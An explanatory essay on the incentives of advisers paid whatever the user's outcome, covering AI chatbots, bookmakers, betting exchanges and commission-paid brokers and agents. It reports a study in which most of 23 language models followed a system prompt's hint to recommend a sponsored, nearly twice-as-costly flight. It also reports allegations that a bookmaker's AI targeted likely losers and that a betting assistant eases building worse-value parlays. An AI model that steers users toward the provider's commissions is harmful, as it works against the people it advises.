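# AI advice platforms that are paid whatever the user's outcome: incentives and remedies

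## What it means to be paid regardless of the user's outcome

Many people now ask AI chatbots questions they once asked a professional, a relative or a search engine, such as which fund to buy, whether a symptom needs a doctor, or whether to sign a lease. The companies behind the chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), earn money from subscriptions, usage charges and, in some cases, advertisements. These payments do not depend on what happens to the user afterwards. An *outcome-indifferent intermediary* is a go-between that earns the same from a transaction or conversation whether the customer's decision turns out well or badly. Stockbrokers on commission and financial planners on a fee have long worked on similar terms. The old question of whether people can get good advice from someone who loses nothing by giving bad advice now applies to software that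 hundreds of millions of people consult.

Suppose a woman with $10,000 in savings asks a chatbot whether to move it into a particular stock fund, and the chatbot recommends the fund. If she buys, she ends the year either $800 up or $2,000 down. What the adviser earns depends on who pays. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI is turning ChatGPT into a personal finance assistant*. The other sums are invented: an advertiser pays 5 cents for each of ten advertisements beside the conversation, a broker takes $50 for carrying out a purchase, and an adviser who shares the gain takes 10% of it.

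| Source of the adviser's income | She buys and gains $800 | She buys and loses $2,000 | She does not buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| Advertiser | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Broker's commission | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Share of the gain | $80 | $0 | $0 |

Only the adviser who takes a share of the gain earns more when the fund does well. The broker's $50 depends on whether the client buys the fund, not on how it performs.

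### The provider's income as a sum

All four arrangements fit one formula:

Income = F + a × n + s × q + r × G − L

F is the fixed part, such as a subscription. The provider earns *a* for each of *n* interactions, such as a question or an advertisement next to the answer, and *s* for each of *q* sales. G is the user's gain in dollars, which is negative when she loses money, and *r* is the provider's share of it. L is expected liability, the chance that the provider will have to compensate her multiplied by the amount. If there is a 1% chance that the provider will have to compensate her for a $2,000 loss, L is $20.

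A provider is indifferent to the outcome when *r* and L are both zero, because nothing else in the sum depends on how the decision turns out. The subscription brings in $20 a month whether she gains $800 or loses $2,000.

In a different condition, *opposed interest*, the intermediary earns more when the customer loses, so *r* is negative. A firm that takes the other side of her investment, for example, pays out $800 if she gains and keeps $2,000 if she loses. Bookmakers have a reputation for earning this way, though many aim to profit whichever side wins.

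In *third-party payment*, someone other than the user pays the adviser. The fund company gives the adviser $50 when the woman buys the fund, and she pays nothing. The adviser therefore has a financial interest in whether she buys the fund but not in how it performs.

Even when *r* is positive, the adviser's interests can differ from the user's. The gain-sharing adviser in the table takes 10% of gains and bears none of the losses. On average, an even bet to win or lose $4,000 earns the woman nothing but earns that adviser $200, more than twice what the adviser would earn from the fund's good year.

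With AI, the company is paid, not the model that writes the answer. Pay can therefore affect the advice only through what the company does: how it trains the model, how much computing it uses for each answer, and what it writes in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a user usually does not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested such instructions in flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. A company can therefore let a positive *s* affect the advice users see with very little effort.

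One argument for paying a provider the same whatever the user chooses is that it then has no financial reason to steer her. A judge draws the same salary whether the plaintiff or the defendant wins, and most people would be alarmed by any other arrangement. A surveyor who inspects a house for a flat fee can advise the buyer not to buy it, whereas an estate agent who gives the same advice loses a commission. Evidence on commission selling supports this argument. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites research in which insurance agents on commission recommended *dominated products*, which leave the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible case.

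But the argument holds only if *s* is zero as well as *r*, and a provider can lose that neutrality without changing its subscription price. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a future in which a user goes from a credit card recommendation to an application inside ChatGPT, with the help of partners such as the financial software company Intuit. If a partner paid OpenAI for each application, OpenAI would be in the same position as the broker in the table.

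The judge's and the surveyor's pay gives them no reason to favour one answer, but other institutions give them a reason to get the answer right. The losing side can appeal against a careless judgment, and the buyer can often sue a surveyor who misses rot in the roof. A chatbot provider with *r* and L at zero also has no reason to favour one answer, but it lacks this outside pressure to get the answer right.

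### Care that the user cannot see

An adviser who gains nothing by steering users also gains nothing by taking care, which is the case against indifference. Economists call the underlying problem *moral hazard*, the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the loss and cannot see how much care was taken. The textbook example is a driver with full insurance who stops locking the car.

For the woman with $10,000, care would mean asking about her debts and how soon she will need the money, looking up the fund's fees, and searching for a cheaper fund that holds the same shares. Suppose this extra work costs the provider 10 cents in computing and saves her $50 a year in fees. It is plainly worth doing. But the provider on a subscription collects $240 either way and is 10 cents poorer for the trouble, while an adviser with a tenth of her gains would collect about $5 for it. (How large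 a share it takes to buy a given amount of care is a separate calculation.)

Bobbi Rebell, a certified financial planner, makes this kind of complaint in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026), saying that an AI is "not asking you all the questions." Morga notes that certified planners have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice, while AI tools do not. Rebell calls what is missing a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the client's interest. A duty that clients can enforce makes L larger than zero in the formula.

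Providers still take some care over their advice. OpenAI reports that it worked with more than 50 finance professionals to build a test of ChatGPT's answers to hard personal finance questions, on which the default model scored 79 out of 100. The obvious reason to spend money on such a test is to keep customers. Reputation ties pay to outcomes indirectly, even when no contract mentions the user's result.

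A provider that is paid whatever the user's outcome still loses income if bad advice makes customers cancel. Let V be the future income that the provider expects from a customer, *d* the chance that she cancels after bad advice, and *e* the chance that she cancels after good advice. Giving bad advice instead of good then costs the provider (*d* − *e*) × V. For example, a user who asks for a restaurant recommendation knows by the end of the meal whether it was good, because she has eaten in enough other places to compare. If 10% of users cancel after a bad recommendation and 2% after a good one, and V is $240, a bad recommendation costs the provider about $19, compared with the few cents it might cost to check the reviews.

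Suppose she asks where to put her pension. One fund returns 6% a year after fees, and another, which holds the same shares but charges a higher fee, returns 5.5%. After a year the gap on $10,000 is $50, and an ordinary week in the stock market can move her balance by more than that. After 30 years she has about $49,800 in the more expensive fund and would have had about $57,400 in the cheaper one. Her statements show that her money has grown almost fivefold, but they don't show the missing $7,600. She is therefore as likely to cancel after the bad advice as after the good, so *d* equals *e* and the reputational cost of the bad advice is zero.

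An incentive based on reputation can be worse than no incentive. A saver who judges the chatbot by the year's return will credit it for recommending a high-fee fund when the market rises and blame it for recommending a low-fee one when the market falls, so reputation rewards luck. It can also reward flattery, since users can always tell whether an answer pleased them.

Economists call services like the pension tip *credence goods*, meaning goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck trace the idea to Darby and Karni, who in 1973 added it to an older classification of ordinary, search and experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying, and an experience good, such as a meal, after trying it. Darby and Karni's typical example of a credence good was repairs.

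*The Economics of Credence Goods* separates two meanings of "credence good" in the literature. In the first, buyers know what they want but cannot observe what they got. For example, a household that pays for low-emission electricity cannot tell it from any other kind. In the second, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) use the second meaning in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. This is the meaning that fits AI advice, because a user can read the whole answer and still be unable to tell whether it was right for someone in their position.

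Buyers of credence goods can do some checking themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a motorist can inspect the replaced part to see whether the repair was necessary. A saver can look up a fund's fees, if she knows that fees matter. Outsiders can also check. A newspaper could put the same pension question to ten chatbots and publish the answers, which would raise *d* for every provider. Such tests work best when there is a clear right answer, as with two funds that hold the same shares, and much less well when the advice depends on one person's health, debts and family.

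*Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So users do judge the advice, but by the quality of the reasons given, which they can see. A fluent argument for the more expensive of two funds would probably persuade them. User satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice for the same reason. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. We would expect that result if the advice were good, but also if it were mediocre and users couldn't tell.

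### How many people ask AI for advice

How much this matters depends on whether people ask chatbots about restaurants or pensions. They ask about both, in very large numbers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and classifies 49% of messages as "asking", meaning requests for information or advice that would help the user know more or decide better. That category includes simple factual questions, such as who was president after Lincoln. A narrower category, practical guidance, made up about 29% of messages, and more than a third of those were requests for tutoring or teaching.

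Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much stricter test, counting only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. About 6% of conversations qualified, in a sample that began with a million. Of those that qualified, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Most of these are more like the pension example than the restaurant example.

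OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots. Of all adults, 20% use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice.

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary more, mostly because the survey questions differ. OpenAI says that over 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions and other financial planning. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup poll from spring 2026 in which 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance had used AI. Only three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the share of all adults is nearer 14% than the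 20% in Morga's headline. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) puts use of any kind at 25%, but only 9% of adults had made a saving or spending decision based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 retail investors in Britain, 54% of whom had used AI for investment information.

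Few of these people trust the advice much. In the Gallup poll, just 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money. But distrust only helps users who can check the advice elsewhere, and the people who rely most on AI often have few alternatives. Kemp reports that among Americans under financial stress who sought guidance, 21% had used AI and 14% a professional adviser. Among those Gallup classes as financially fulfilled, the shares were 15% and 60%. Anthropic also found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

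Anthropic's transcripts do not show what people did with the advice after the conversation ended, and the company suggests follow-up interviews to find out. OpenAI is better placed to know, because ChatGPT can read a user's balances and investments when she links her financial accounts. If the woman with $10,000 linked hers, OpenAI could see what happened to her money.

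## Bookmakers and betting exchanges

A bookmaker always learns how a customer's decision turned out, because it has to settle the bet. In the popular view, a bookmaker keeps a *balanced book*, which means it moves its odds until the right amount of money is on each side, pays the winners out of the losers' stakes, and keeps the same profit whoever wins. A bookmaker that really did this would be a clear example of an intermediary whose income doesn't depend on the outcome.

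*The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026), a set of lecture slides, explains how a balanced book would work and then argues that bookmakers do not balance their books. In its example, customers stake 800 on Aryna Sabalenka to win a tennis match and 200 on Emma Raducanu. The bookmaker decides to pay out 950 of the 1,000 whoever wins, which guarantees it a profit of 50. It therefore offers odds of 950/800, or 1.1875, on Sabalenka and 950/200, or 4.75, on Raducanu. These odds are the amount a winning customer gets back for each unit staked.

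In practice bets keep coming in, and the bookmaker can't change the odds on bets it has already taken. Suppose the stakes at these odds turn out to be 900 and 100 instead.

| Bookmaker's profit | Stakes of 800 and 200 | Stakes of 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabalenka wins | 50 | −68.75 |
| Raducanu wins | 50 | 525 |
| On average, if Sabalenka's true chance is 80% | 50 | 50 |
| On average, if Sabalenka's true chance is 90% | 50 | −9.38 |

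The second book is a long way out of balance, yet if Sabalenka's true chance is 80% the average profit hasn't moved: 0.8 × (−68.75) + 0.2 × 525 = 50. This follows from the rule that Whelan says bookmakers actually use to set odds:

D = (1 − m) / p

Here D is the odds, p is the bookmaker's estimate of the chance that the bet wins, and m is its profit margin. With a margin of 5%, the rule gives 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875 for Sabalenka and 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 for Raducanu, the same odds as before. Each unit staked on either player then pays back 0.95 on average, so the bookmaker expects to keep 5% of the money staked, however the bets are split between the players. This depends on p being accurate. If the bettors' estimate was better and Sabalenka's chance was really 90%, the unbalanced book would lose about 9 on average, while the balanced one would still make 50.

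In both books, the bookmaker profits from customers' losses, since its average profit of 50 is what the customers lose between them. But when the book balances, one customer's winnings come out of another's stake, so the bookmaker has no reason to prefer that either one wins. With 900 staked on Sabalenka, the bookmaker is almost 600 better off if she loses, so its interests are opposed to those of her backers, who staked most of the money.

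### Bookmakers take positions

Odds are easy to look up, but bookmakers rarely publish how much money customers put on each side. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, got both from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 American football season. The 285 entrants made 19,770 picks on 242 games. They picked against a point spread, a handicap the bookmaker sets to give each side of the bet a roughly even chance. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks fell on one side, and only a fifth of games split between 50–50 and 55–45. Most games would have split close to 50–50 if the bookmaker had been trying to balance its book.

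The imbalance was also predictable. Entrants preferred favourites, especially those playing away from home, which drew 68% of the picks in their games. A bookmaker that wanted balance could have increased the handicap on those teams until the picks evened out. Levitt argues that the bookmaker instead made it just large enough for the popular side to win a little less than half the time. Picks on visiting favourites won 47.8% of the time. He calculates that, across all games, bettors should win 49.45% of their bets instead of 50%. On the usual terms, where a customer risks $110 to win $100, that raises the bookmaker's gross profit by 23%, from 5.0% to 6.16%.

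The risk of these positions is small because a bookmaker's losses on one Sunday tend to be offset over the season. Levitt estimates that a bookmaker taking such positions on about 250 games a season would end a season with a gross loss less than once in a hundred years.

The picks came from a contest in which entrants paid $250 and competed for prizes, rather than betting money on individual games. Such a contest also rewards unpopular picks, though that should have made the split more even. Paul and Weinbach later tested Levitt's account in *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, using actual basketball bets at four bookmakers, and favourites drew a disproportionate share there too.

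The evidence that bookmakers charge more for the popular side is weaker than the evidence that they take positions. Whelan describes a 2016 study by Flepp, Nüesch and Franck of a German bookmaker's football bets, in which about 80% of the money was on there being three or more goals. The bookmaker did nothing to discourage these bets, and their average return was the same as for bets on fewer goals. It lost money when a match had three or more goals and made money otherwise.

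*Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) analyses the records of six illegal bookmaking operations, most of which the Brooklyn District Attorney's office seized between 1995 and 2000. The largest operation took nearly $200 million in bets a year. It could have reduced its risk at little cost by placing bets with other bookmakers, but it never did. On a representative day, its result could range from a loss of $210,000 to a gain of $250,000, and Strumpf estimates that it had about a one in three chance of losing money over a year. A much smaller operation hedged roughly every other day but still carried some risk. Strumpf acknowledges that bookmakers who get arrested may be unusually reckless, but notes that accounts by bookmakers who were never arrested describe the same practices.

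Strumpf also found that the larger operations used what they knew about individual customers to set their odds. A customer who almost always backed the New York Yankees got worse odds on the Yankees, and by Strumpf's estimate was willing to pay an extra 4.2 cents for each dollar bet. On a tape from one operation, a clerk discusses a man who has backed the New York Knicks again: "Don't he realize the boss is charging him four points extra?" The practice added only about 0.3 percentage points to the largest bookmaker's revenue per bet, because few customers were that loyal and their bets were small.

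The best evidence on legal bookmakers today comes from the companies themselves. In his blog post *The Balanced Book Myth*, Whelan reports that DraftKings, the second-largest US sports bookmaker, has begun to publish how the money on its bets is split. He shows six markets on two baseball games, which he describes as typical, and finds very few lines close to an even split.

Monthly results also suggest that FanDuel's book was not balanced. FanDuel's *T1 2026 Sports Wagering Report* (2026), which the company presented to the Massachusetts regulator, shows that customers staked $237 million in October 2025 and $235 million in November. FanDuel kept 7.5% of the money in October and 13.5% in November. A balanced book would have given it roughly the same share in both months, unless customers had switched to very different kinds of bet.

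### What happens to customers who win

A bookmaker with a balanced book could welcome skilful customers, since other customers' losses would cover their winnings, but a bookmaker that takes positions pays those winnings itself. If a customer knows that Raducanu has a 25% chance of winning, a stake of 100 at odds of 4.75 will return 118.75 on average, and the bookmaker will pay the average profit of 18.75.

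The simplest defence is to stop taking that customer's bets. Britain's Gambling Commission asked some of the largest online operators how often they do this, and its chief executive published the results. According to Rhodes (2025), in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators*, the operators had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million active accounts, or 4.3%. They had closed about half of the restricted accounts. They had cut the maximum stake on 62%, often so severely that the customer could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum. (Many accounts suffered both.)

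Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. These figures imply that operators had restricted about 8% of accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. The proportions are approximate because two operators had trouble supplying the data.

More than half of the restricted accounts were losing money, probably because bookmakers pay more attention to the kind of bets a customer places than to whether those bets have won. A customer's results so far reflect both skill and luck, and only the skill matters to the bookmaker. This would also explain why operators left about 92% of winning accounts unrestricted. Most of those customers have been lucky, and the bookmaker can expect to win the money back.

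Operators in Britain can legally restrict successful bettors. As Rhodes puts it, "Being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law." The Commission wants operators to be open about their restrictions but doesn't see it as its job to forbid them.

A bookmaker that profits when its customers lose also has a reason to encourage losing customers to keep betting. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal and two members of the House of Representatives accused FanDuel of giving champagne, Super Bowl tickets and a personal "VIP manager" to a customer with a gambling addiction (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The customer staked $18.5 million and lost more than $1.5 million.

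MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (2026), citing The New York Times and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that DraftKings trained a machine learning model on its customers' betting records to direct advertisements at people with a history of losing. A customer has since filed a proposed class action in Boston, accusing the company of finding the gamblers most likely to lose and sending them more promotions (Tupikova, *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers*, 2026). DraftKings denies wrongdoing (ReadWrite, *DraftKings AI*, 2026), and no court has ruled on the claim. The Massachusetts regulator has told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how every licensed bookmaker in the state uses AI.

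The DraftKings case suggests that letting an AI adviser see what happens to its users may not be enough to improve its advice. Bookmakers can already see exactly how much each customer wins or loses with them. If the allegations are true, DraftKings used this information to find customers who would lose more, and it earns more when they do.

### Exchanges and prediction markets

A betting exchange matches customers who want opposite sides of the same bet, for a fee. It doesn't set odds or take bets itself. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) explains how this works on Betfair, the largest exchange. Jim wants to bet £1 on Italy to beat Germany, and Alice has offered odds of 4.3. Betfair holds Jim's £1 and £3.30 of Alice's money until the match ends, then gives the winner the £4.30, minus a commission on the winner's profit, typically 2% in recent years.

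Betfair therefore earns about 7p if Italy win and 2p if they don't. This gives it a tiny financial interest in an Italian win, but it collects something either way. An exchange also has no financial reason to exclude a skilful customer, because the people on the other side of the bet pay that customer's winnings.

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket use a similar system. Their customers trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to an even chance. In a filing with its federal regulator, Kalshi gives its standard trading fee as 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. It charges no further fee when the result comes in. InGame (2026), a gambling news site, compared the main American platforms' fees in a guide last checked on September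 1, 2026. The table applies those rates to a customer who accepts an existing offer of 100 contracts at 50 cents each, for a total of $50, and holds them until the result.

| Platform | Fee per contract | Fee if the customer wins | Fee if the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.07 × P × (1 − P) | $1.75 | $1.75 |
| Polymarket (US) | 0.05 × P × (1 − P) | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Robinhood | 2 cents | $2.00 | $2.00 |
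| DraftKings Predictions | 2 cents | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Novig, single bet during a game | 0.03 × P × (1 − P) | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Novig, multi-leg bet | 0.10 × P × (1 − P) | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| FanDuel Predicts | 2% of the payout | $2.00 | $0 |

Most of these fees are the same whether the customer wins or loses, so the platform is financially indifferent to the result. FanDuel Predicts even earns slightly more from a customer who wins, whereas FanDuel's ordinary betting business makes money when customers lose.

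These platforms earn the same whichever side wins, but their revenue still depends on how customers bet. All of them earn more when people trade more, as trading apps do. Kalshi's fee for a contract at 50 cents is also nearly three times its fee for one at 90 cents, so it earns the most per contract when the odds are even. Novig charges nothing for a single bet before a game starts, but its rate for a multi-leg bet is more than three times its rate for a single bet during the game.

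The exchange Kalshi advertises on its website that "there is no house" and "We don't win when our customers lose" (Davis-Diver, 2026, *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*). But an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on the exchange and does win when the customers it trades against lose. Kalshi Trading is a market maker, which means it continuously offers to buy and sell so that customers can find someone to trade with. At least two class actions accuse Kalshi of misleading customers. The *Hallman v Kalshi complaint* (2025) alleges that Kalshi acts as "the house" through its affiliates.

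Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara has called one of the lawsuits baseless. She says the company's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, gets no preferential treatment, makes no profit, and accounted for less than 6% of market making in sports in November 2025 (O'Boyle, 2025, *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm 'Not Profitable'*). On O'Boyle's figures, 6% would still be about $310 million of trades in one month. According to official filings, Kalshi Trading's purpose is to seek profit, so its lack of profit may reflect its skill more than its incentives.

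Kalshi Trading's small share of trades can matter because the affiliate gains far more from a customer's loss than the exchange earns in fees. If a customer buys 100 contracts at 50 cents from Kalshi Trading and loses, the affiliate collects $50, nearly 30 times the exchange's $1.75 fee. On the other 94% or more of sports trades, Kalshi earns only the fee. The company is much closer to being indifferent to whether customers win than a bookmaker is, but not as close as it advertises. An exchange could remove doubt about its indifference by having no trading affiliate.

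Even an exchange with no stake in who wins doesn't protect its customers from each other. Whelan studied more than 200,000 football matches on Betfair and found that people who post offers generally do better than people who accept them. In his Germany–Italy example, customers who accept the posted odds can expect to lose about 0.7% of their stakes before commission. On Kalshi, many of the people posting offers work for quantitative trading firms and hedge funds. Davis-Diver describes the special benefits these firms receive for trading there, and Kalshi charges anyone who posts an offer only a quarter of the fee for accepting one. The exchange needs these professionals to trade there, and ordinary customers pay for their participation.

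### AI assistants offered by the house

FanDuel put an AI assistant called AceAI into its betting app, beginning with about 1% of its customers. At launch, according to the Daily Racing Form, it covered only American football and basketball. It could answer questions such as how many points LeBron James had scored in his last three games. It could also build a bet on request, such as one combining a touchdown by Lamar Jackson with six assists by Jayson Tatum. According to Hello Rookie's *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries*, FanDuel has since added soccer in time for the 2026 World Cup, and customers have made 158,000 queries.

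FanDuel told the Massachusetts regulator that its AceAI assistant gives customers statistics for their own research and turns their plain-language requests into betting slips. The company says it designed the assistant not to give "any bet guidance, recommendations, advice." AceAI also looks for signs of problem gambling, directs customers to help and alerts FanDuel's staff.

An assistant can affect what people bet on without recommending anything. The combination of Jackson and Tatum is a *parlay*, a bet that pays only if all of its parts, called legs, come true. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes AceAI as a tool for building parlays. They are tedious to assemble by hand, but a customer can ask an assistant for one in a sentence. They are also much worse value for the customer than single bets, because the bookmaker's margin applies to every leg.

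Under Whelan's pricing rule, a bookmaker's margin on a parlay grows with the number of legs. If the legs are independent and each has a margin of 5%, a parlay with k legs has a margin of 1 − 0.95^k, which is 9.8% for two legs, 14.3% for three and 18.5% for four. On a $10 stake, the customer loses an average of 50 cents on a single bet and $1.85 on a four-leg parlay. Legs from the same game, such as Argentina winning and Lionel Messi scoring, are not independent, so the bookmaker has to price the combination separately, and the customer has no simple way to check that price.

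Published figures on actual parlay margins are harder to find. FanDuel's report to Massachusetts gives a single margin for all its bets, 11.8% over seven months. The Gipster (2026), an anonymous betting blog, puts parlays at 24.4% of American stakes in 2024 and 53.7% of bookmakers' revenue. If that is right, the margin on parlays was about 3.6 times the margin on other bets, which is close to what the formula gives for four legs. But the blog doesn't attribute its numbers to a regulator, so the calculation from the pricing rule is more reliable.

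FanDuel therefore stands to gain if AceAI leads customers to add legs to their bets or to bet more. Hello Rookie, which earns money by referring people to bookmakers, says that customers who use a research tool feel more confident and are more likely to bet. It offers no evidence, but the reasoning is plausible. The confidence would mostly be misplaced. Levitt found little sign that any of his 285 entrants could systematically beat the bookmaker, and they were probably keener and better informed than most bettors. FanDuel's odds already take account of a player's last three scores, which are public.

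Independent tipsters have different incentives. MonsterGPT, a chatbot that predicts winners, costs $77 a month, and Rithmm, which lets customers build their own prediction models, starts at $30. Neither price depends on whether the tips win. These companies have little reason to want customers to lose, but they have a strong reason to convince them that tips are worth paying for.

No study appears to have measured the quality of AceAI's help, or whether customers who use it lose more. FanDuel has not disclosed even the share of queries that lead to a bet. It could easily find out whether AceAI's users lose more, since it has a complete record of every customer's results. When only 1% of customers had the assistant, FanDuel could have compared their losses with everyone else's, and choosing that 1% at random would have made the comparison a proper experiment.

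## Brokers paid by commission

A stockbroker's commissions are the s × q term in the formula for an adviser's income, where s is the payment per sale and q is the number of sales. A broker can earn more commission by *churning*, which means persuading customers to trade more than is good for them, or by *product steering*, which means recommending whichever product pays the broker most.

Even a flat commission gives a broker a reason to churn. Suppose the woman with $10,000 pays her broker $50 for every purchase or sale, and every fund on offer returns 6% a year. If she buys one fund in January and keeps it, she earns $600 and pays $50. If the broker talks her into switching funds in April, July and October, she makes six more trades and pays a total of $350. Her gain for the year falls from $550 to $250, and the $300 difference goes to the broker. She may never notice, because every fund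 she held went up.

A commission can lead a broker to steer customers only if it differs between products, and a single sale is enough to harm a customer. On June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two one-year bonds linked to Microsoft's share price. They cost the same, and both repaid the customer's money in full unless Microsoft's shares fell below $22.68, in which case the customer could end up with shares worth less. The bonds differed in the interest they paid the customer and the fee the bank paid the broker.

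| On $10,000 invested | Better bond | Worse bond |
|---|---|---|
| Interest to the customer | $1,125 (11.25%) | $900 (9%) |
| Fee to the broker | $215 (2.15%) | $309 (3.09%) |

A broker who sells the worse bond gains $94 and costs the customer $225. Recommending the worse bond earns the broker more on average as long as it is at least 70% as likely to sell as the better one. Customers bought more than ten times as much of the worse bond as of the better one.

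### Identical bonds with different fees

The Microsoft bonds come from *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), a study of reverse convertibles, which are bonds that pay high interest but can turn into shares if the share price falls. Financial products usually differ in so many ways that a broker can defend almost any recommendation. Reverse convertibles have so few features that Egan could find pairs in which one was plainly a dominated product. US law also required the banks to publish the fee they paid brokers on each bond.

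Egan's 2014 working paper covers 3,066 one-year bonds issued between 2008 and 2012, of which 142 either dominated another bond or were dominated by one. The better bonds paid 1.6 percentage points more interest on average, yet customers put 16% more money into the worse ones. Brokers' fees were 1.12 percentage points higher on the worse bonds, and typically twice as large according to the published version.

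Ignorance alone would not produce this pattern. If customers came across the bonds at random, those who found the better one would buy it, while some who found the worse one would keep looking. The better bonds should therefore have sold more. Egan's explanation is that brokers chose which bonds to show customers.

Egan had records of sales but not of conversations, so the claim that brokers steered customers is an inference. The sample of 142 bonds is also small, but the same pattern appears in the full set. Among bonds with similar interest, credit risk and exposure to share prices, a fee one percentage point higher was associated with about $447,000 more in sales, when the average bond raised $1.64 million. Customers had no reason of their own to prefer a bond with a higher fee.

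Egan also estimated that if brokers' incentives matched their customers', risk-adjusted returns would rise by 0.8 percentage points a year. Customers would still lose money because a well-meaning broker would reduce the time it takes to find the best bond but not eliminate it.

### Trained customers visit the sellers

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent trained customers to life insurance agents in India to find out what the agents say. The customers memorised scripts, filled in a form straight after each visit, and didn't know what the researchers were testing.

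The main choice was between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life or endowment policies, which combine insurance with saving and cost far more. For a 35-year-old man who wants 500,000 rupees of cover (about $10,000), the 2013 working paper compares an endowment policy at 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years with a term policy at 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. By the paper's calculation, if he bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates paying 8%, his family would have more cover in every year, and he would finish with 50% more money if he lived.

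In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the customers say explicitly that they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, but still only 9% of agents recommended term insurance. The first experiment after these trials consisted of 299 visits, according to a policy memo from the research centre IFMR LEAD (2011). In that experiment and the later ones, agents recommended dominated products 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the script.

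Commissions explain much of this. One Indian bank that sold MetLife policies could earn up to 35% of the first year's premium on a whole life policy and 25% on a term policy. At those rates, the endowment policy above would earn the seller 8,815 rupees in its first year and the term policy 692. Most of the gap comes from the endowment policy's larger premium. If both policies paid 25%, the endowment policy would still earn the seller nine times as much, so equalising the percentages would leave most of the incentive to sell it. According to a 2016 version of the study, agents seemed to aim for the largest premium, not the amount of cover the customer needed.

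But agents did not always push the product with the highest commission. In one experiment, the researchers randomly varied both what the customer needed and what the customer mistakenly believed would be best. The agents' recommendations followed the mistaken belief as much as the need, even when the right product would have earned them a higher commission. This is probably because an agent who contradicts a customer may lose the sale and earn nothing. A commission therefore rewards agreeing with customers as well as steering them, so customers who are mistaken about what they need may buy the wrong policy.

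The researchers also tested three things that might improve the advice:

- When customers mentioned that they had already spoken to another agent, the advice got better.
- Customers who seemed to know more about insurance got better advice than those who seemed to know little.
- From July 2010, India's regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, which linked insurance to investments. Agents became much less likely to recommend it, and recommended whole life policies instead, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose.

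*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) describes an American study in which trained customers brought different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently risen. Others were bad for an adviser's income, such as a portfolio of index funds, which track the whole market for a very low fee. Advisers tended to encourage customers to chase past returns, which leads to more trades. They also pushed professionally managed funds with higher fees, even when the customer already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Advisers would have served those customers better by telling them to change nothing, but they would not have sold any funds.

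### Trading without a commission

Many American brokers have stopped charging commissions on share trades. Much of their trading income now comes instead from *payment for order flow*, in which a market maker, such as Citadel Securities or Virtu Financial, pays the broker for sending it customers' orders. The market maker profits by buying at a slightly lower price than it sells at. Any part of that profit that it pays the broker can't go to the customer as a better price.

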